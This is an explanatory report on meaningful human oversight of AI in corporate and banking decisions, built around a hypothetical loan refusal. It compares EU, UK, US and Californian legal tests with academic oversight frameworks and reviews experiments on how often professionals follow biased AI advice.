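# Meaningful human oversight of AI in corporate decisions, and the case for face-to-face deliberation

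## What does human oversight of AI mean inside a company?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system does or recommends. Companies need these arrangements because they now use AI in decisions that affect particular people, such as whom to interview, what to charge for a loan and whether to pay an insurance claim. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a research seminar report. They describe the job of oversight staff as detecting malfunctions or violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and intervening.

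*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of financial firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported from the same survey that 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, and that 24% were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing the critical decisions. These figures are two years old, and the two regulators are working on an update, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

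"Human oversight" could describe a clerk who reads every file or a committee that looks at a chart four times a year. A hypothetical loan application helps to distinguish such arrangements. A self-employed electrician asks a bank for €20,000 to buy a van. The bank's AI model processes his application and account records, estimates an 11% chance that he will default, and recommends refusal because the bank's limit is 8%. His income fell for four months last year because he had broken his wrist. The records show the drop in income but have no field for the injury that caused it.

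### Where AI enters a company's decisions

The electrician's application is an individual case. The person who oversees AI at this level is a reviewer, an employee or manager who checks an individual AI output before or after it takes effect. Here the reviewer is a loan officer. She can see the application, the score and the account records, and she can phone the applicant, but the model's designers decide what she can see of the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that systems provide confidence scores and a clear rationale, so that the reviewer can judge whether the logic is sound. Without these, the loan officer knows almost nothing about why the model scored the electrician at 11%.

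Managers also use AI to write reports for their superiors. The refusal becomes one entry among thousands in a quarterly report on the bank's lending, which a manager may ask a generative AI tool (one that produces text) to draft. The managers who sign the report oversee this use, and the compliance department and internal auditors provide further oversight. The managers can check the draft against the underlying data, while their superiors normally have only the report. A mistake in the report is also harder to notice than a wrong refusal. The electrician knows that the bank turned him down and can complain, but nobody outside the bank knows that a paragraph about self-employed borrowers has dropped out of a draft. Chiu (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting*, examines a related practice, the use of these tools to write the reports that companies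 must publish, and finds legal and regulatory risks for firms alongside many potential benefits.

The third place is the board, the group of directors who are legally responsible for directing a company or supervising its management. Managers run the business from day to day. At the bank, they bought the model, set the 8% limit and hired the loan officer. The board typically appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. *Rethinking board oversight*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes the conventional view that the board's main job in big public companies is to monitor internal operations, compliance with outside rules, and the conduct of managers and employees. Many directors do not work at the company full-time and depend heavily on the papers that management prepares for them and the answers to their questions.

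So AI can reach directors through management's papers even if they never use it themselves, and some do use it. Featherstone, Haksever and Chang (2025), in *AI in the boardroom*, mention minute-taking as an attractive use, and warn that directors who rely on AI outputs without proper oversight risk personal liability (a later section covers directors' legal duties). A director can also have a chatbot condense the board papers before a meeting. Suppose the chatbot condenses the lending report at the electrician's bank to "credit quality stable", and the board then approves use of the model for loans to small firms. Nobody inside the bank sits above the directors to check how they reached that decision. Shareholders, regulators and courts may look into it, but usually afterwards, so the directors have to oversee themselves.

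Some evidence suggests that executives find AI advice persuasive. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* cites a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives reported more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. SAP sells business software that includes AI, and the executives surveyed may not sit on boards. The figure also measures reported confidence rather than what executives do with a particular piece of advice.

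Regulators have begun to divide the work between these levels. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, issued guidelines on AI risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that boards and senior management must regularly review AI policies and risks, that each institution should keep an inventory naming its AI systems and the people accountable for them, and that AI for credit decisions and insurance underwriting needs stricter controls than AI for proofreading e-mails. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) lists human oversight as one of several controls, alongside data governance, testing, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management. The guidelines take effect in two phases, in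 October 2027 and October 2028.

Petrin, on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026), argues that boards and management remain responsible for overseeing AI once it is in place, and that a successful lawsuit over harm from AI can be a red flag that obliges them to pay closer attention.

### Three ways to oversee the same loan

Under the first arrangement, a person approves each decision. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The Governance Framework for AI*, which explains a scheme devised by Singapore's government, calls this "human-in-the-loop" and says that no decision takes effect without an affirmative act by a human. The AI recommends refusing the loan, and nothing happens until the loan officer confirms the refusal or decides otherwise. If she telephones the electrician, learns about the wrist and grants the loan, that is an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

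Having a person approve each case is slow and, less obviously, a poor way to find patterns. Suppose the model approves 61% of employees but only 52% of self-employed people with the same income and debts. A loan officer who handles ten self-employed applicants a week would see about one fewer approval than at the employees' rate, and she could not tell that from chance. Over 10,000 such applicants, the gap would mean 900 fewer approvals.

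The second arrangement is monitoring with the power to intervene. The model sends the electrician his refusal within seconds, while a supervisor watches a stream of outputs and alerts and can pull out a case, reverse it or switch the model off. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls this real-time monitoring "human-on-the-loop". Singapore's term is "human-over-the-loop", and its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) clarified in 2020 that the human's role is supervisory. DBS, a Singaporean bank, chose this arrangement for a model that looks for money laundering so that the model could classify transactions itself, Computer Weekly reported.

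Monitoring works when problems look unusual. The electrician's score of 11% against a limit of 8% looks like an ordinary refusal, so it triggers no alert, and unless he complains the supervisor will probably never open his file. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may proceed anyway if nobody has built a way for it to refer the case to someone.

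Review of aggregate results comes later still. Every quarter, a committee at the bank looks at approval rates, defaults and complaints across all applicants. It can find the nine-percentage-point gap that the loan officer could not, and have the model changed. This kind of review is a main tool of what AI Forum New Zealand calls "human-in-command", the broader model in which people shape how a company uses a system and evaluate it over time. The review comes too late for the electrician, who by then has bought a smaller van or borrowed elsewhere.

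Aggregate figures also have a gap, because the bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends to him. Its default statistics cover only the people it accepted, so a model that is too strict with the self-employed can still look excellent in them. Overrides supply a little of the missing data. If the borrowers whom loan officers accepted against the model's recommendation repay as well as everyone else, the committee has a reason to suspect the 8% limit or the score behind it. The evidence is weak, though, because the officers chose borrowers who seemed likely to repay.

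The PDPC advises companies to choose between these arrangements according to the severity and probability of harm, and gives medical diagnosis as a case for human-in-the-loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. That seems right for the electrician but is less convincing for the 900, whom nobody would find by looking at one file at a time. A bank that cares about both kinds of error will want more than one arrangement. A board cannot approve each loan or watch a live feed, so what it knows about the model comes almost entirely from aggregate results, in reports prepared by other people or AI tools.

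### When a person approves but does not oversee

All three arrangements can exist on paper and achieve nothing. In this report, oversight is meaningful when the human has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, and uses them. The next section covers the legal tests for meaningful oversight. Oversight commonly falls short of this standard in two ways, which people often confuse.

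Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system fails to flag. The loan officer might notice the four thin months, suspect an innocent explanation, and refuse the loan anyway because 11% looks more like the result of a calculation than her suspicion does. With a different applicant, the model might fail to flag a forged payslip, and she might miss a misspelt employer's name that she would have noticed before she used the model.

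Rubber-stamping is formal human approval of an AI output without an independent assessment of it. It differs from automation bias, which is a tendency to give the output too much weight. A loan officer who studies a file for half an hour and still relies too heavily on the model's score shows automation bias but is not rubber-stamping. If she distrusts the model but confirms its refusals unread because there are 200 of them in her queue, she is rubber-stamping. Training about the model's weaknesses might help in the first case but would do little in the second, where she needs fewer files or more time.

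In either case, an outsider can learn very little from the signature. The European Data Protection Supervisor argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term it takes from the researcher Ben Wagner. It advises companies whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

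One possible safeguard is to involve more people. In deliberation, members of a group exchange reasons and information before deciding, and may change their minds. Three loan officers who each tick a box on the electrician's file have only voted. They would be deliberating if one said she had previously seen this pattern of income after injuries, and another then looked at the records again. Deliberation is face-to-face when the people are in the same room, rather than communicating by video, by telephone or in writing.

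### The claim about meeting face to face

Some scholars of company law think this last kind has a special place at the top of companies. Patrick O'Malley (University of Navarra) and Peter Underwood (University of Auckland) are guest editors of the themed issue announced in Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance's call for papers, *AI and The Corporation* (2024). In an introductory article, they write that the "human face-to-face element will remain fundamentally important" in corporate governance, the system by which people direct and control companies (O'Malley and Underwood, 2026).

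Their article asserts this without testing it. They present the statement as a belief, citing earlier work by O'Malley, and in the next sentence move on to "the human factor and human oversight", which is a wider idea. The one trial they describe examines how well chatbots compare Shell and BP as employers, not how boards meet. This is not a serious fault in an introduction meant to identify questions rather than settle them, but readers who want to know whether the statement is true will have to look elsewhere, after first deciding what it means. "Fundamentally important" could mean that boards decide badly unless they meet in person, or only that they would lose something if they stopped doing so.

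The statement also combines three claims: the decision-makers must be human, they must decide as a group, and the group must meet in person. O'Malley's chapter from the year before, *Generative AI Systems and Corporate Governance, Compliance and Liability* (2025), addresses only the first. Its summary predicts that AI will test "the human component of top corporate decision-making" but doesn't mention meeting in person.

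The bank's decision to extend its model to small firms could have some of these properties without the others. If the chief risk officer makes it alone, the decision is human but not collective or face-to-face. If seven directors argue it out over video, it is human and collective. It has all three properties only if the seven meet in person. Even then, they may all have read the same chatbot's summary, which leaves out the paragraph about self-employed borrowers. Meeting in person will not recover that paragraph unless somebody thinks to ask for it.

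Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Whether the decision-makers must be human depends partly on law and responsibility, and partly on how well people and AI systems judge. The claim about groups is best tested by comparing people who decide together with people who decide alone, preferably when both have been given faulty AI advice. Testing the claim about meeting in person requires comparing similar groups with the same information and the same task, some meeting in a room and others on a screen. A study showing that seven directors decide better than one would not be evidence for or against meeting in person.

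## What makes oversight meaningful rather than nominal?

Oversight is nominal when a person has a formal role in a decision but no real influence on it. Companies can have a reason to prefer nominal oversight, because several laws give people extra rights against fully automated decisions. Having an employee click "confirm" costs little and appears to take the company outside those laws. Regulators and courts have therefore had to decide how much the employee must do. Most of their tests cover authority and knowledge, but few mention time and hardly any concern the employee's motives.

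### The rule against token gestures

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. European regulators treat the article as a general ban on such decisions, so it protects people whether or not they complain.

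Despite the ban, a bank may leave a decision to a computer if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give his side and contest the result. The GDPR gives only limited support to the idea that decision-makers must be human, because a bank can either automate under an exception and accept the duties that follow, or involve a person, in which case the ban does not apply.

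Banks could abuse this by involving a person in name only. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes European guidelines that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much people take part and at what stage. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the same guidelines' warning that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. It also says that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

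Considering "all the relevant data" is difficult in the electrician's case, because a loan officer could study everything in the electrician's file and still not learn about his broken wrist. Human intervention after a refusal can work better here. An older text from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites European guidance that the reviewer should also assess any additional information the person provides. The electrician can then explain about his wrist, but only if he knows that he may object and takes the trouble to do so.

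The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines meaningful oversight more ambitiously, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. It calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A loan officer with authority, competence and a complete file might satisfy the guidelines on Article 22 without improving anything. The EDPS's definitions are not a legal test, but they address whether customers are better off because of her involvement, which the guidelines do not.

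### SCHUFA and Uber

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 22 to credit scores in Case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for the probability that a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

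The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with poor scores in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA wouldn't owe her an explanation of an automated decision.

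After SCHUFA, what happens in practice matters more than who formally decides. But the judges did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", and the rate at which staff follow the score doesn't settle the question. If loan officers confirm 97% of refusals, they may be rubber-stamping, or the model may be right about 97% of the time. The ruling also concerned a score from an outside agency, whereas the electrician's bank runs its own model, so it both scores him and refuses him. The court's reasoning suggests that Article 22 would still cover that refusal if it went through a loan officer who nearly always follows the score, although the court did not have to decide such a case.

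In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that the decisions were automated. Uber replied that employees in a specialist team had investigated the signals and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act, partly because it had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. In a companion ruling, the court also ordered Uber to give drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them.

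The Uber rulings require a company to prove human involvement. At the electrician's bank, a policy that officers review every refusal would be weak evidence. Records showing that officers had opened account histories, telephoned applicants and sometimes changed the result would be much stronger. The rulings don't establish how much of this is enough, and a Dutch appeal court's judgment does not bind courts in other countries.

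### Two newer definitions

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as a person's reliability or economic situation. The Act doesn't define the phrase more fully, though ministers may do so by regulation. The ICO text on token gestures predates the Act, so it is evidence of the regulator's earlier thinking rather than a guide to the new wording.

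The UK Act also makes less depend on whether human oversight is meaningful. Companies may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the person and let him comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, including health data. The electrician's broken wrist is health data, so a UK bank would, oddly, face stricter rules if it added a field for injuries to its automated model than if it left them out.

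California has the most concrete definition. Rules that the state's privacy agency completed in 2025 cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise, from January 2027, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

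California's rules thus require the reviewer to do some work, not just to have the authority to intervene. A company cannot comply merely by giving an employee an override button that she never has reason to consider pressing. However, the rules set no minimum time or quality standard for the review, so a company may well claim that its staff "analyse" an output in forty seconds.

### What the EU AI Act adds

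The EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision, so a company cannot avoid its oversight duties by adding a reviewer. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The electrician's bank bought its model, so the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

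Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (a later section covers how often it occurs). These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

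Under Article 26, the bank itself must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and, where the bank controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The bank could therefore break the law by giving an excellent override function from a vendor to someone without the necessary training. "Support" might include enough time for each file, but Article 26 does not mention time.

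Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examined a near-final version of the EU AI Act and found Article 14 to be a loose collection of requirements. These range from the very concrete, such as a stop button, to the vague, such as a "proper" understanding of the system. They also object that the article singles out automation bias when many other biases, exhaustion and lack of motivation can spoil a review. They expect standards bodies to fill in some of the detail, but in a dispute the courts would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

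Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14's list covers understanding the system's output but does not mention its input, which is the gap that matters most to the electrician. A loan officer could correctly interpret the 11% default risk as the model's estimate for someone with these records, yet fail to ask what the records left out. The bank's duty under Article 26 to use relevant data helps a little, but it applies to the data as a whole, so one missing fact about one applicant would probably not breach it.

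These duties do not bind the bank yet. They were due to apply to credit scoring and recruitment from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before then, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery. Until December 2027 the electrician has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

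### Effective challenge at American banks

American bank regulators have long had a similar idea, "effective challenge", which applies to models rather than to decisions about individual customers. It comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7, which was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of national banks. Effective challenge meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depended on incentives, competence and influence, and influence came from formal authority, stature within the bank and support from senior management.

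On 17 April 2026 the two agencies, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but changes the description of the challengers, who need expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer includes incentives, although the new text mentions conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

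The older text better explains why people inside a business fail to object. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, and may think a model is safe simply because its results look favourable. Lending managers at the electrician's bank could easily make this mistake if the bank judges them by the number of defaults, because a model that is too strict with the self-employed would make them look good.

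The 2026 guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so it covers a conventional credit model but not a chatbot that summarizes a report on that model for the board. Banks must decide for themselves what controls such a chatbot needs.

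Effective challenge could reveal the model's lower approval rate for self-employed applicants, but it would probably miss the electrician's wrist, because people who validate a model rarely call applicants.

### What an effective reviewer needs

Legislators and judges wrote these tests for different purposes, and none contains a general account of why oversight works. Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, propose one. They start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

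Causal power means that the loan officer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no causal power, and neither does an override that her colleagues routinely ignore. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. She wouldn't need to understand the model's mathematics if she knew that the model handled interrupted incomes badly and that a phone call might explain the interruption.

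The other two conditions concern the reviewer herself. Self-control means she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who used an override to reject good candidates would have power, knowledge and self-control, but would still make the results worse.

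Sterz and colleagues regard competence as something that helps a person meet the conditions, and they count time pressure among the factors that undermine oversight. Neither competence nor time is itself a condition. A reviewer who has only seconds cannot learn what she needs to know. In an extreme case she also lacks causal power, because she cannot press the button before the decision takes effect.

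Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) to define moral responsibility. By that definition, if the loan officer has no way of finding out why the electrician's income fell, she is not morally responsible for the wrong refusal, even though her name is on it. The managers who bought the model and set her workload may be. Sterz and colleagues stress that legal responsibility is a separate matter.

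The requirement that a reviewer have fitting intentions is the hardest condition to turn into a rule, because nobody can inspect her motives, though her incentives are easier to examine. Sterz and colleagues describe a reviewer who must file a report whenever she overrides the system. If she doubts that she can justify an override, she may let a wrong output stand. They also warn against giving one person conflicting roles, such as recruiting the best candidates and checking that the system treats candidates fairly.

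Motivation can also suffer when the task is badly designed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. This suggests that people may start with good intentions but have little chance to act on them. The workshops were small and aimed at designing better interfaces, so they are not evidence of how many errors reviewers miss.

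### From the reviewer to the whole arrangement

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions but shift attention from the individual to the organisation. They divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the people responsible notice it and interpret it correctly. This breaks epistemic access into steps that can fail separately. Nobody recorded the electrician's injury, which is a failure of availability. If a note about it had been on the ninth page of his file and the loan officer had missed it, that would have been a failure of detection.

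Intervention requires a capable person and a feasible action. Capability includes willingness as well as authority and skill, so the newer framework retains something like fitting intentions, though less prominently. Feasibility covers the effort, cost and urgency of intervening. A loan officer may have full authority to telephone every applicant, but doing so may not be feasible.

The framework also has several layers of oversight. Some people check individual outputs as they appear, developers or managers look for patterns over longer periods, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Anyone who finds a problem they can't solve can pass it to another layer. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system, they found that splitting oversight between two people risked leading each to assume the other was responsible. Adding a second reviewer therefore doesn't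 automatically improve oversight.

The two works also disagree, at least in emphasis, about how to tell whether oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues judge it by whether the person meets the conditions, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Suppose a loan officer has authority, good information, energy and good intentions, but the refusals she overturns are no more likely to be mistakes than those she confirms. By Gaube and colleagues' measure, her oversight is ineffective. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she must lack epistemic access, since she evidently doesn't know which refusals to overturn. That reply is consistent with their definition, but it means someone has to check the results before saying whether her knowledge was sufficient.

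In lending, however, the bank has no repayment results for the people it refused. A regulator can check before any harm occurs whether the loan officer has a working override, the right records and a manageable workload. These conditions are therefore a more practical basis for a legal rule than results, although results are better evidence that the rule is working where a company can measure them.

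### How the legal tests compare

The table compares each legal test with the four conditions. The entries for the AI Act draw on the comparison by Sterz and colleagues, who found little in the Act that corresponds to the condition of fitting intentions.

| Test | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | Authority to change the decision | Competence; all relevant data | None | None | Time; facts missing from the records |
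| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the decision follows the score | None | None | None | A threshold for "strongly"; why people follow the score |
| Uber rulings | Proof of more than a symbolic role | Staff qualifications and knowledge | None | None | How much review is enough |
| UK 2025 Act | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | None | None | A definition of "meaningful" |
| California's rules | Authority to make or change the decision | Ability to interpret the output; analysis of relevant information | None | None | Time; quality of the analysis |
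| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Authority; ability to override or stop | Understanding of the system and its output; training | Freedom to disregard the output; awareness of automation bias | Almost none | Understanding of inputs; an explicit requirement of time |
| Effective challenge (US) | Standing and influence | Expertise | None | Independence; incentives in the 2011 text | Individual customers; generative AI since 2026 |

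The last two columns contain the main lesson for companies. A bank could satisfy the wording of several tests by appointing a competent officer with full authority, even if she has more cases than she can get through and a bonus that depends on clearing them. A court might still find her involvement symbolic, as the Amsterdam judges did in the Uber case, but it would have to rely on the general word "meaningful" or on the company's lack of evidence.

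None of the tests requires reviewers to deliberate as a group or meet in person. The AI Act comes closest. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must, with some exceptions, separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. This is a rule about independent judgment, and the reviewers need never speak to each other. These laws also concern decisions about individuals, so the lack of a group requirement does not settle how a board should decide.

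### A loan officer with authority but no time

Suppose the electrician's loan officer has 200 recommended refusals to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which gives her two minutes and 15 seconds for each. She may override any of them without permission. Her screen shows the score, the 8% limit and twelve months of account records, but not which factors raised the score. Checking a doubtful case properly, including a call to the applicant, takes her 15 minutes.

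She has causal power over any one file, but much less over the whole queue. She can check only 30 of the 200 refusals properly, so her approval of the other 170 can be little more than a click. If ten of the refusals are mistakes and she picks her 30 files at random, she will on average open one or two of the ten. Her epistemic access is even worse, because she can't see why the model scored the electrician at 11% and has no time to ask him. Her intentions may be excellent, but by the 180th file her self-control may be in doubt too.

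Under the guidelines on Article 22, her authority and competence would count in the bank's favour, but in most cases she does not consider all the relevant data. The bank would have similar trouble meeting California's requirement to review and analyse the output with other relevant information. In the UK the bank would have to argue that two minutes with a score and a bank statement is "meaningful". Following Uber, it would also need evidence of what she did with each file, and the timestamps would count against it. The AI Act is harder to apply. The bank has given her authority and could give her training, so the outcome might depend on whether the "support" that Article 26 requires includes a manageable workload.

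*EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes real advisers in this position. They had the authority to override a system's classifications, but often could not intervene effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation. According to the same summary, explanations do not necessarily help people recognise when a system is unsuited to a case, and may make them rely on it more. Telling the loan officer that the electrician's score rose because of four months of low income would be accurate, but it would make the refusal look better founded than it is.

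The bank would need 50 hours of work a day to give every refusal 15 minutes, which means almost seven officers instead of one. If it reasonably decides that this is too expensive, it could select fewer cases for review (a later section compares such arrangements) or admit that it automates most refusals and look for a valid exception under Article 22. If it relied on the contract or consent exception, the electrician would have a right to human intervention and could tell someone about his wrist.

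## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments, people's choices have matched bad AI advice anywhere from slightly more often than chance to about nine times in ten. The results vary partly because researchers define "wrong" differently. Some planted factual errors in the advice, and others planted a preference for one sex or ethnic group. Several also measured how often people agreed with the AI, which is a poor measure of harm.

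Suppose the model at the electrician's bank recommends 100 refusals, of which 90 are right and ten are mistakes. One loan officer confirms them all, so she lets ten mistakes through. Her colleague overrides 20, but he can't tell which ones are wrong, so his choices are effectively random. On average, he approves two deserving applicants and 18 whom the bank should have refused. He looks far more independent than she does, but he leaves the bank with 26 mistakes, made up of the 18 bad loans and the eight wrongful refusals he didn't override.

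Harmful reliance means accepting wrong advice when one would have decided correctly without it. To measure it, researchers need to know the right answer and have a comparison group without AI, because people make many mistakes unaided. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from the more demanding goal of appropriate reliance, which means stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting it when it is right.

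### Bankers and recruiters who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), ran an experiment similar to the electrician's case. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first created a pool of applicants from just over 500 members of the public in Italy and Germany. To simulate a job, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

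The researchers used the results to train a "generic" kind of AI, which took account of gender and nationality, and a "fair" kind, which used neither. The generic kind's grades strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. Recruiters looked for people who could add, while bankers looked for people who would repay a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their choices had performed. About a third worked without AI, and the rest saw grades from either the fair or the generic system. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

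Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory grades as often as the fair ones, so the warning apparently made no difference. *Fair decision making* (2024), from the EU Policy Lab, the JRC unit behind the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow advice from an unfair system as from a fair one. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think the bankers approved whatever a biased program recommended.

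Even a weak influence can do damage if it always favours the same group. Suppose recruiters hire one person from each of 1,000 pairs, each with a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and the man always gets the higher grade. If the recruiters follow the grades 55% of the time, they will hire 550 men and 450 women. Something similar happened with nationality in the experiment, where professionals who used the generic AI became less likely to choose Italians.

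The result for gender is less certain. According to the conference paper, professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, the fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) give the same account in the summary of their full report on the same experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. But their detailed analysis describes both systems as reducing discrimination against men, and finds a clear reversal against women only among male professionals.

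The full report also suggests that banks cannot rely on staff surveys to detect automation bias. Professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who reported ignoring it. They also rated the discriminatory system as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had told them which they were using.

### Résumé screeners who copied the AI's preferences

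Wilson, Sim and colleagues found very different results in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited people online in the United States and analysed the choices of 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two résumés had the names of white men and two had the names of Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and they discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore chosen two candidates from one group and one from the other.

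Participants worked first without AI and then with recommendations that the researchers had made up. For well-paid jobs such as construction manager, they favoured the white candidates in 49% of rounds without AI. This share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the two white men, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the two non-white men. When the researchers used a milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real language models, the recommendations for well-paid jobs favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

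The American study's 90% can't be compared directly with the JRC's 55%. The 90% is the share of rounds in which people picked both recommended candidates, while the 55% is the share of pairs in which they picked the better-graded one. The tasks also differed, since Wilson and colleagues made the four serious candidates equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer anyone and lost nothing by letting the AI choose. The JRC's applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and the professionals had their own opinions about these. This difference between the tasks seems the most likely explanation for the gap, although no experiment has tested it directly. The 90% is therefore best taken as a measure of how far biased advice can move people who have little preference among the candidates.

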